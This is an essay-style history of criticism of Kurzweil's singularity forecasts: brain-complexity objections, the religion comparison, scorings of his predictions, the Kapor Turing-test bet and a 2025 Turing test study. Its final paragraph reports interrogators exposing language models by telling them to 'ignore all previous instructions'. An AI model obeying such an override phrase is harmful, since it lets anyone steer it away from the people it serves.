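By these rules Sam was right to say "I don't know", and Novella was right to be firmest about the pills. Shermer broke the second rule when he announced that human-level AI was centuries away, since he was not an AI researcher and those who were disagreed about the date by many decades. He could not see how anyone would soon program something as complicated as a mind. Randi had got into trouble with a similar argument, that he could not see how anyone would ever model something as complicated as the climate. Randi's mistake was worse, because climate scientists had already done what he thought impossible, while no one had yet built a human-level machine.

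Loxton's advice is hard to follow when people disagree about who the experts are. A sceptic who wanted to defer to expert opinion in 2010 would first have had to choose between researchers trying to build general AI and their more cautious colleagues in the rest of the field.

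## Objections about the brain, and the comparison with religion

Many scientists and journalists who criticised the singularity made one of two objections. Some said that fast hardware would not produce a mind until somebody understood how brains work. Others said that the singularity was a religion presented in technical terms. IEEE Spectrum published both objections in its special issue of June 2008, for which the editors mostly invited people who had not publicly taken a side.

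Glenn Zorpette, who introduced IEEE Spectrum's singularity issue in *Waiting for the Rapture*, was scathing about immortality. He asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, without offering an argument, "Because we all know it's wrong." But he also called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and expected a machine to become conscious one day, as did three of his contributors, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. Koch and Tononi (2008) thought that people would create consciousness artificially, though perhaps not in the way described in the most popular scenarios. The magazine's disagreement with Kurzweil was therefore mainly about his timetable and mind uploading, and much less about whether a machine could ever think.

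### Counting the brain's signals

John Horgan wrote the issue's main article on neuroscience, and later updated it as Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, using brief electrical pulses called spikes. Horgan began with a calculation that many singularitarians used. If the brain has a quadrillion (10^15) synapses and each processes ten spikes a second, it performs 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil had estimated that reproducing the function of every brain region would take the same computing speed, and some supercomputers had exceeded it by the time of Horgan's update. Horgan objected that the calculation leaves out what the spikes mean.

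Neuroscientists call the missing part the neural code, the rules that turn spikes and other brain processes into perceptions, memories and intentions. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons fire faster as a stimulus grows stronger, which suggests that the firing rate encodes the information. But the timing may matter too. The sequences 010101 and 100011 each contain three spikes, so they would mean the same thing in a code based on rate but could mean different things in one based on timing. Other researchers looked for the code in the joint activity of many neurons. Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried, by contrast, found single neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of a particular person, such as Bill Clinton. Koch doubted that any neural code would be as simple and universal as the genetic code.

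Horgan also drew on the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that hormones, genes and other processes also handle information, so counting spikes may underestimate the brain's power by many orders of magnitude. A thousandfold underestimate would delay Kurzweil's forecast by less than nine years on his own curve, but by about 17 years at the rate AI chips have actually improved.

Rose also imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. He argued that nobody could work out from the recording what he was feeling, because his response depends on his whole history, including a day in childhood when a bus almost ran him over. Horgan concluded that a mind is too complicated to extract from a brain and move to another medium. This does not follow, because people can copy a recording without understanding it, as with a tape in a language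 they do not speak. If Rose's brain still holds traces of the near miss, a complete copy would hold them too. A different difficulty for uploading is that nobody knows the neural code, so nobody knows which details of a brain a copy has to include.

Horgan wrote that specialists in real brains found the singularity "laughably naïve", and quoted the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel, who said that nobody had "the foggiest notion" how brains make minds. But another specialist, Sejnowski (2010), was far more hopeful in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, and pointed out that the US National Academy of Engineering had made reverse-engineering the brain one of its grand challenges. Horgan himself was less gloomy in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), where he was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack the neural code within a few decades. He compared such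 a code to quantum mechanics, which lets physicists predict and manipulate matter although it leaves much about matter puzzling. An engineer would need only that kind of practical understanding of the brain to build a thinking machine.

### The brain's design and the size of the genome

When people called the brain too complicated, Kurzweil usually answered that its design comes from the genome, which is small. He repeated this argument at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, and Ganapati reported his calculation in the Wired article *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record. That makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by Kurzweil's count. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated those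 25 million bytes with about a million lines of code. Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

Ganapati also quoted an estimate by Dharmendra Modha of IBM that simulating the human brain would need 3.2 petabytes of memory, about 130 million times Kurzweil's figure. The figures are compatible, because a running simulation must store the state of every connection, whereas Kurzweil was counting the instructions for growing them. He was referring to this gap when he wrote, in a passage Horgan quoted in Scientific American, that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

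The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome holds a set of molecular tools and conditions for using them, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He estimated, for example, that Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply, to about 12 bytes. But RHEB activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, which biologists learned from experiments, not from its sequence. Myers thought that deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating the whole of development.

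He also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter the sequence of an unknown protein into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. He was right, but that year DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the shape into which a protein folds, which he had listed as a first obstacle.

Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome. He had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum, for example, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion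 times.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts, just as the number of transistors in an Intel chip does not show that Microsoft Word is simple. He accepted that neurons of one type resemble one another, but said that each is also unique in ways the genome does not specify. He also complained that Kurzweil had never said how much scientists already knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how anyone would measure either. Without a starting value, "exponential growth" in that knowledge cannot be used to predict a date.

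On the narrow question of information, Kurzweil had the better argument. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, and however irregular the digits look, they contain no more information than the program and the number of digits requested. Similarly, when proteins interact according to the laws of chemistry, they add no information to what is already in the genome and those laws. Additional information has to come from outside, through experience or chance. The Intel example works only because programmers wrote Microsoft Word separately, so Word corresponds to what a brain learns, which Kurzweil had excluded. The snowflakes do not refute him either. Every healthy baby has a different set of neurons, so a working brain cannot depend on one exact set, and a short program could vary them at random. The exact set might matter a great deal, however, for a copy of one particular person.

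Myers was right about how little anyone could do with this information. A short description can be very hard to find. Someone given a thousand digits from partway through pi, for example, would struggle to guess the short program that generates them. A short description can also be hard to use. The genome can be short because a living cell reads it, and chemistry, the egg and the womb provide much of what development requires. A programmer would have to simulate all of that or find a way round it. Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes is therefore not the length of any program that would run on a computer.

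Steven Novella, the neurologist who had called Kurzweil "essentially correct" the year before, assessed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He thought Myers was too harsh but closer to the truth. Novella argued that there is no brain before it interacts with its environment, since the visual cortex needs sights and the language areas need speech to organise themselves. He also suspected that progress on the brain would get harder as it went on, as it had in speech recognition, Kurzweil's own field, where each further gain in accuracy had taken more effort than the one before. Gene sequencing had sped up smoothly because the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first.

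### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a similar suspicion in "The Singularity Isn't Near", which Technology Review published in October 2011 and which centred on it. They accepted that computers would get faster, but argued that a thinking machine also needs new software, which "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

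According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves thought programmers could try to get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, but that none of these would succeed by 2045. Understanding would come too slowly because of what they called the complexity brake, the need for more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as scientists go deeper into a natural system. Duplication would fail because a scan shows the parts of a brain but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight cannot be simulated from knowledge of its anatomy alone. Creating a mind from scratch would take too long because AI research showed no sign of exponential improvement and would meet the same brake. Extracts in *Existential risk from AI*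 add that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, thought that research on cancer and on whole economies had slowed in the same way. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both descriptions fit the history of physics, so the complexity brake cannot hold for every science at every stage. Allen and Greaves would have needed to measure progress in neuroscience to show that it was slowing.

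In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written to answer such objections. Allen and Greaves had said that laws of progress "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared his own to the laws of thermodynamics, which let us predict how a gas behaves even though we can't predict the path of any one molecule. The comparison is weak. Irregularities in a gas cancel out because it contains so many molecules moving almost independently, whereas a technology depends on a limited number of companies that compete for the same customers and copy one another's methods.

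Kurzweil had a better answer to his critics' claim that evolution and environment had individually refined every circuit in the brain. Specifying each of 100 trillion connections individually would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, which is more than the genome can hold. So evolution cannot have shaped each circuit separately, although experience can do so. He also said he was looking for "biologically inspired methods" that would speed up work on AI, and denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does the same things.

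AI Impacts thought the dispute depended on whether brain science and AI were progressing fast enough, and that Allen had not given enough evidence to tell. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that no one needed to understand the brain, because scanning makes it possible to simulate systems that people do not understand. Allen's point that a diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight is a fair reply to that. But Cannon was right that a machine can match people at intellectual work before scientists can explain how people do it.

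### Machines trained on data

Kurzweil had shared the assumption he was now defending himself against, that machine intelligence would depend on understanding the brain. In a 2005 interview quoted by Econlib (2005), he said that to get the software "we need to reverse-engineer the human brain", and he expected effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s. In *The Singularity*, an essay for the website Edge, he conceded that hardware without such knowledge would be no more than a very fast calculator. He and his critics disagreed about how long reverse-engineering the brain would take.

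The AI systems of the 2020s write prose and software and do mathematics, and their makers built them without the deep science of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought such software required. The makers connect a great many simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts its data well. They did not copy the systems from a brain scan, derive them from a genome or decipher the neural code, and they still understand only part of what the networks have learned. Allen and Greaves had considered building machines from scratch as one of three routes, but dismissed it because AI seemed to be progressing slowly in 2011.

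Kurzweil was wrong about the route too, but parts of his case look better in hindsight. He told the 2010 Summit that even a perfect simulation of a brain would do nothing until somebody trained it. If the inherited design is compact, most of what an adult knows must come from learning, so a fairly short learning program with enough data might be able to do a lot. The code that trains a modern network is tiny compared with the numbers the network learns. That does not confirm his estimate of a million lines of code, which he derived from biology, and he did not present the genome argument as a forecast of this kind of AI.

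The objection still applies fully to uploading, which aims to reproduce one person's brain, so training on data is no substitute. A network trained on a man's letters might imitate him well, but it would not be the backup of his mind that Kurzweil promised.

### The rapture and the cult

Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, in which Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves sinners behind. The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", and Horgan borrowed the phrase to end his IEEE Spectrum article. "The singularity is a religious rather than a scientific vision," he wrote. The Dish, a popular political blog, quoted the passage in *The Singularity* (2008). Horgan found the yearning behind this vision understandable, but thought engineers and scientists should be working on problems such as poverty, nuclear proliferation and climate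 change.

Horgan's language grew stronger. In a 2009 essay, which the science writer Carl Zimmer quoted in Scientific American, he admitted that part of him enjoyed imagining an IQ of 1,000, but called the movement "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". A year later the New York Times implied that the singularity deserved attention because accomplished people believed in it. Horgan answered in Scientific American that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. This is a good reply to an appeal to authority, but it does not address the other arguments for the singularity.

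The word "cult" suggests a group that shuts out dissent, which does not describe the Summits well. Horgan called the 2008 Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful", but he was there to debate Kurzweil. The novelist Cory Doctorow also saw a resemblance to religion but, in an article reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, could not decide whether the singularity was "a spiritual or a technological belief system". He noted that Kurzweil had written one book on how the singularity would come and another on how to stay healthy until it did, so that people who lived right would survive long enough to leave their bodies behind.

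Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, worked out the comparison in detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He concentrated on the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil and found the following parallels with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
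| What will put it right, and soon | God | The evolution of technology |
| What people will become | Angelic beings in purified bodies | Minds that run as software |
| Where they will live | A new kingdom without evil | Cyberspace |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Progress is inevitable |

Kurzweil was open about some of the religious themes Geraci identified. He called his own work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Other writers fit the pattern less well, including Kevin Warwick, who expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. Ronald Cole-Turner's *The Singularity and the Rapture* made a more recent comparison, with the futures described by popular evangelical authors such as Hal Lindsey.

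Geraci used Japan to argue that these hopes come from a particular culture. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, sacred power can be present in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. These beliefs do not require anyone to leave the body behind. Geraci inferred that a society's religious background influences what its members want from robots and which research they are willing to fund. He wrote that Kurzweil's predictions were important "whether or not they are plausible", and did not conclude that they were false.

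### Nordmann's explanation

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), another contribution to the IEEE Spectrum issue, Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, also asked why so many people believed such a story, but looked for the answer in how modern research works. He pointed out that large projects now bring together engineers, physiologists and physicists who cannot check one another's claims. They are strict about extraordinary claims in their own subjects but have to take their partners' on trust, and all of them want the project to succeed. As a result, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes".

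This explains why people with no interest in immortality repeat the forecasts, which religion does not explain. It also fits Zorpette's observation that the impressive achievements of people who spoke about uploading and nanomachines were usually in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology.

Nordmann was less convincing about technology itself. He objected to the extrapolation of Moore's law and argued that he had seen less progress in his life than his grandmother had in hers. She was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. One reader wrote that he had shared this impression until he listed the changes since about 1957. Another noticed that the magazine's timeline of inventions showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Such lists, like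 Kurzweil's milestones, depend on who draws them up. The first reader also pointed out that a machine could start improving itself whether or not change had accelerated over the past century.

One extrapolation that Nordmann considered foolish now looks more plausible. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and that researchers would need to know much more about how thoughts relate to events in the brain to change this. Brain interfaces did not become as fast as speech by 2020, but in 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first participant in its study had used its implant to speak in real time.

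### What the believers' hopes imply about the forecast

Kurzweil answered his critics at the 2009 Summit by saying that people dismiss an achievement as soon as they understand it, as they had with gene sequencing and self-driving vehicles. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who disliked much of the event, granted that this was an important reply to anyone who rejects an idea just because it sounds incredible. It could also be used against Zorpette's claim that "we all know it's wrong". But the reporter also asked whether, by the same reasoning, the singularity would seem mundane when it came.

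Kurzweil could answer the charge of religion by saying that his interest had a practical origin. In his essay for Edge, he explained that most inventions fail because the market is not ready for them, so he began studying trends to time his own. That may well be true, but the origin of his interest, whether practical or religious, cannot show whether he was right.

Vinge, whom IEEE Spectrum gave the last word in its issue, had a stronger defence in his 1993 essay. He had named a period and described what the world would look like if he was wrong, which prophets seldom do. He also promised nobody salvation and doubted that any route would be safe. The Singularity Institute was even more pessimistic about what would happen by default. Pessimism alone does not make a forecast scientific, since apocalyptic religion can also predict damnation, but it makes wishful thinking a poor explanation of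 why these people believed it.

When Horgan later interviewed Yudkowsky and called the singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. For him, the question was whether a machine's improvements to itself would keep accelerating or die out, and the answer does not depend on anyone's religious hopes.

He was accusing Horgan of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Someone who hopes for an outcome on religious grounds may also have good evidence that it will happen. A health official who said in 1970 that smallpox would be gone within ten years was announcing the imminent end of an ancient evil, much as Geraci's prophets did. That prediction was correct, as the last natural case occurred in 1977.

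A forecaster's hopes matter when other people have to rely on the forecaster's judgement. They are a reason to discount Kurzweil's choice of milestones, his faith in supplements, or a vote at a conference that attracted enthusiasts, but not the price of computer chips, which anyone can look up, or Good's argument, which anyone can check for a faulty step. The claim that hope biases the forecasts also needs evidence. Zorpette complained that singularitarians expected their miracles within a "conveniently short" period that gave them hope of living for ever, but the dates predicted for human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's collection showed almost no such pattern.

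The comparison with religion explains a good deal about the movement, though very little about machines. It helps explain why a forecast about computing attracted promises of eternal life and the resurrection of the dead, why Time put immortality on its cover, and why audiences cheered. It fits uploading far better than the intelligence explosion, which involves no soul, salvation or reward for the faithful.

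### Whether the subject deserved study

Horgan and Nordmann both thought that talk of the singularity distracted from real problems. Nordmann wanted societies to debate the technological changes already under way, and Horgan wrote in 2010 that nobody should take Kurzweil seriously. This objection assumes that the forecast is false or concerns the distant future. If superhuman machines had even one chance in ten of arriving by the middle of the century, a few dozen scholars studying the consequences would hardly be a distraction. Geraci's reason for studying the subject, that these ideas were already influencing public discussion and official reports, holds even if the chance is zero.

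In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of AI researchers on the long-term future of AI, led by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members were on the whole sceptical of an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity. But they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex AI systems, so that these would not act in unexpected ways.

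The panel's report reappeared in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues and published by Springer, an academic publisher. The editors treated the singularity as a subject for debate and followed most of the essays with a response from another author. Robin Hanson, for example, responded to the Institute's paper on the intelligence explosion, and Vinge and Kurzweil each responded to Modis. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith instead of reason, and Vinge and the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov replied. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether software immortality was science or faith.

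Several of the book's contributors worked for the Singularity Institute, so it does not prove that universities had accepted the subject. Perhaps most usefully, Eden and colleagues separated the hypothesis that software will improve itself beyond human intelligence from the "radically different" hypothesis that enhanced people will conquer ageing and death, and gave each its own part of the book. A scholar could then dismiss the promise of immortality as faith and still argue about the intelligence explosion on its merits.

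## How the predictions have turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions about life in 2009 that were specific enough to check. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) counted 86 per cent of them as correct or nearly so. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, asked volunteers to mark the same predictions, and *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reported their figure as 42 per cent. Kurzweil and the volunteers were comparing the same book with the same year, so most of the gap must come from how they scored the predictions.

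Kurzweil often predicted that people would use a technology without saying how many. One working product makes such a prediction true if he meant that somebody would use it, but ten million buyers may not be enough if he meant that most people would. He also expected people in 2009 to create most of their text by speaking to computers. People still typed most of it, but he still marked the prediction "partially correct" because good dictation apps had just come out for mobile phones.

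A simple tally also gives an easy prediction as much weight as a bold one. Volunteers in Armstrong's second round of marking had instructions to ignore how trivial a claim was (*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*), so even a forecast that was certain to come true would have counted as a success.

A few predictions can be checked without interpretation. In the 1980s Kurzweil wrote that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997, but *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book, swaps the two years.

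### "By 2009, computers will disappear"

In March 2002, Kurzweil predicted that glasses and contact lenses would write displays directly onto people's retinas, using electronics too small to see. His remarks were published as *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002), and the passage contains six checkable claims.

A lenient rule would count a claim as true if any product of that kind was in use by 2012. Kurzweil allowed himself a similar margin by considering a prediction for 2010 "essentially correct" if it came true by 2012 or 2013. A strict rule would require the claim to describe ordinary life in a rich country at the end of 2009.

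| Claim for 2009 | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computers disappear into glasses and clothing | True: some garments contained processors | False: people carried laptops and phones |
| Glasses and contact lenses write displays on the retina | True for glasses: some US Army units had them | False |
| These displays provide full-immersion virtual reality | Doubtful: video glasses showed 3D games on a virtual screen | False |
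| Everyone has very fast wireless internet at all times | True: mobile broadband was on sale | False: most people had no smartphone |
| Visiting a website means entering a virtual place and meeting people there | True: people met in online worlds such as Second Life | False: websites were pages of text and pictures |
| Simulated people exist but fall short of human standards | True | True |

Five of the six claims in the passage pass under the lenient rule, and one of those also passes under the strict rule. That claim was a forecast that something would not work yet.

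Kurzweil kept predicting, with later dates, that computers would disappear. IEEE Spectrum quotes him telling the TED conference in February 2005 that this would happen by 2010. In his book of that year, he wrote that computers would become "essentially invisible" at the start of the next decade. In 2010 he judged the book's version correct because people kept computers in their shirt pockets. By that standard, the prediction had already come true before he spoke at TED, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

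The lenient rule therefore counts the prediction as correct only by removing most of its content. The strict rule is too harsh because it gives no credit for seeing the general direction. A manufacturer who prepared in 2002 for small computers with a permanent internet connection would have done well by 2009, although one who had invested in retinal displays would still have been waiting for customers. Kurzweil expected such displays to become common within a couple of years of 2010. A related prediction for 2019 was that telephone calls would routinely include 3D images sent through "direct-eye displays", and Armstrong's volunteers all marked it false.

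### Kurzweil's own marks and Rennie's reply

Kurzweil twice published scores for the predictions in his 1999 book. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that critics were picking out the failures. He counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, together 94 per cent. In his full review, published later, he counted 147 predictions in the same book. He rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and gave his evidence for each.

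His complaint about selection was reasonable, because a list of seven failures cannot show how often someone is wrong. Some of his verdicts are also hard to dispute. He had predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. By 2009 a $500 graphics card came close to that at peak speed, and another $500 covered the rest of the machine. His hardware forecast for 2023, made with the same approach, did much worse and was about eight years too early.

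Other verdicts depend on unusual definitions. Kurzweil marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after including the printer on a person's desk, and noted that processors with several cores would soon raise the total.

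John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, wrote his critique for IEEE Spectrum when only the count of 108 was public. His main complaint was that Kurzweil combined correct statements with slightly wrong ones. For example, Kurzweil was right that portable computers would become lighter and thinner, but in the same passage he predicted that people would commonly wear computers in rings and earrings. He foresaw more technology in classrooms, but he also expected teachers to leave instruction to software and attend mainly to students' motivation and well-being.

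Rennie also examined the prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009. Kurzweil had marked it correct, but they were not common then. A 2008 market survey projected that even in 2015 such chips would make up about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest.

Some predictions would have held up whatever happened. In the main text of his 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would help reduce cancer. In an imaginary conversation in the same book, a woman from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict that. If the drugs had worked that well, readers might have remembered her claim as his prediction.

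Rennie doubted that even the successes required much foresight. Admirers praised Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would go online, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. Minitel makes the prediction weaker evidence of an unusual gift, though no less accurate. Rennie's article shows that Kurzweil's total was too high, but not by how much, because Rennie gave no score of his own.

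### What Armstrong's volunteers found

Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to assess them. Each volunteer received the statements in random order and rated as many as they chose as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. They rated 59 each on average, and Olivia Schaefer rated all 172. Armstrong counted a statement as true if it was true by 2011, two years after the predicted date. He asked volunteers to consider whether each statement would have helped someone making plans in 1999, which discouraged them from rewarding vague claims that looked good only in hindsight.

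A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, but its members did not work in random order, so their result is less reliable. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the 1999 book's predictions for 2019.

| Scorecard | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, full review | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
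| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The remaining answers were "partially correct" in Kurzweil's reviews and "cannot decide" in the others.

Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He thought 42 per cent, and even 30 per cent, was much better than chance. But nobody can calculate a chance rate for statements like these, since almost any adult in 1999 would have done better than random guesses. Kurzweil's predictions should be compared with what other informed people expected at the time. One reader remembered noting in the book's margins, as a teenager, which predictions seemed likely, and offered to look for the copy. A few hundred copies like that would show what readers expected, and would be more useful than another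 panel of judges.

The volunteers who judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 agreed most strongly about virtual reality. All five statements that every judge called false concerned virtual presence or touch. They gave the highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong told them to ignore the pandemic. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, and in 2020 the pandemic arguably made him right, for reasons unrelated to computing.

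Another of Armstrong's readers observed that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology. Carbon nanotube computer chips were still far off in 2020, whereas machine translation on a telephone and the wide use of neural networks had arrived, though often only in the preceding few years. Kurzweil's greater success with software is odd, because his theory was mainly about hardware. It suggests that his general judgement about what people would do with computers was better than his formula.

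### Why the totals differ

Kurzweil's allowance for lateness explains little of the gap between his own score for the 2009 predictions and the score from Armstrong's volunteers. Without the 12 near misses, his score falls only from 86 to 78 per cent, and the volunteers allowed extra time too. Leaving out the statements the volunteers could not decide raises their figure from 42 to 48 per cent, so a gap of 30 points remains after both adjustments.

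Much of the gap between Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers' probably comes from how they read ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that computer databases would hold people's lifetime medical records. He marked this correct because 38 per cent of American doctors reported using full or partial electronic systems, and he pointed out that he had not said the practice would be common. He had also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. He argued that "commonly" did not mean everywhere, and cited apps that were a few months old. A volunteer who asked what life was like for most people in 2009 would have marked both predictions lower.

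The score also depends on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the prediction scored 50 per cent even though the technology did not arrive. Splitting can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, the judge may record four failures where Kurzweil would record one.

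The judges may also have disagreed about the facts. Volunteers might not have known that a product existed, and Kurzweil, who followed new technology for a living, might have overestimated how many people had it. Armstrong could have tested this by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to mark the predictions again.

The drop from 42 per cent for 2009 to 24 per cent for 2019 is partly due to a stricter rule, because the later predictions had to be true in 2019 itself. But the prediction of convincing artificial touch would still have failed with two more years. Kurzweil's defenders suggest that his predictions are right but his dates are too early. If the dates are ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true in about 2039.

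### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is a $20,000 wager, on terms agreed in advance, over whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none would. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the wager. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

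The rules are in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on a committee and together choose a third member. The committee then picks three judges and three people to compete with the machine. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the machine has to meet two conditions:

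- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a machine that the judges could not tell from a person would still fail the ranking condition half the time (ignoring ties), because its place among the four would be random and it fails if it finishes in the bottom half. Each session includes at least three trials, but the published rules do not specify how many the machine has to pass. The committee may have to set that number, and its choice could determine who wins the bet.

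In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not use this to claim an early win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

Kurzweil has prepared an argument in case he loses the bet. In his film, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He wrote that Kapor would then win the money but that his own vision would be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This argument is fair for a prediction made 27 years ahead, where four years is an error of 15 per cent, but it is weaker for his ten-year predictions about gadgets, where three years is an error of 30 per cent.

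The bet is still open. Forecasters on the site Metaculus have put the chance that an AI will pass the Turing test before 2030 at 85 per cent (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36 per cent without that role. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent, which suggests that they were doing more than guessing.

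Five minutes is much shorter than two hours. In 61 per cent of the games the interrogators made small talk, which rarely exposes a language model. They were most accurate when they said something strange, or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this.

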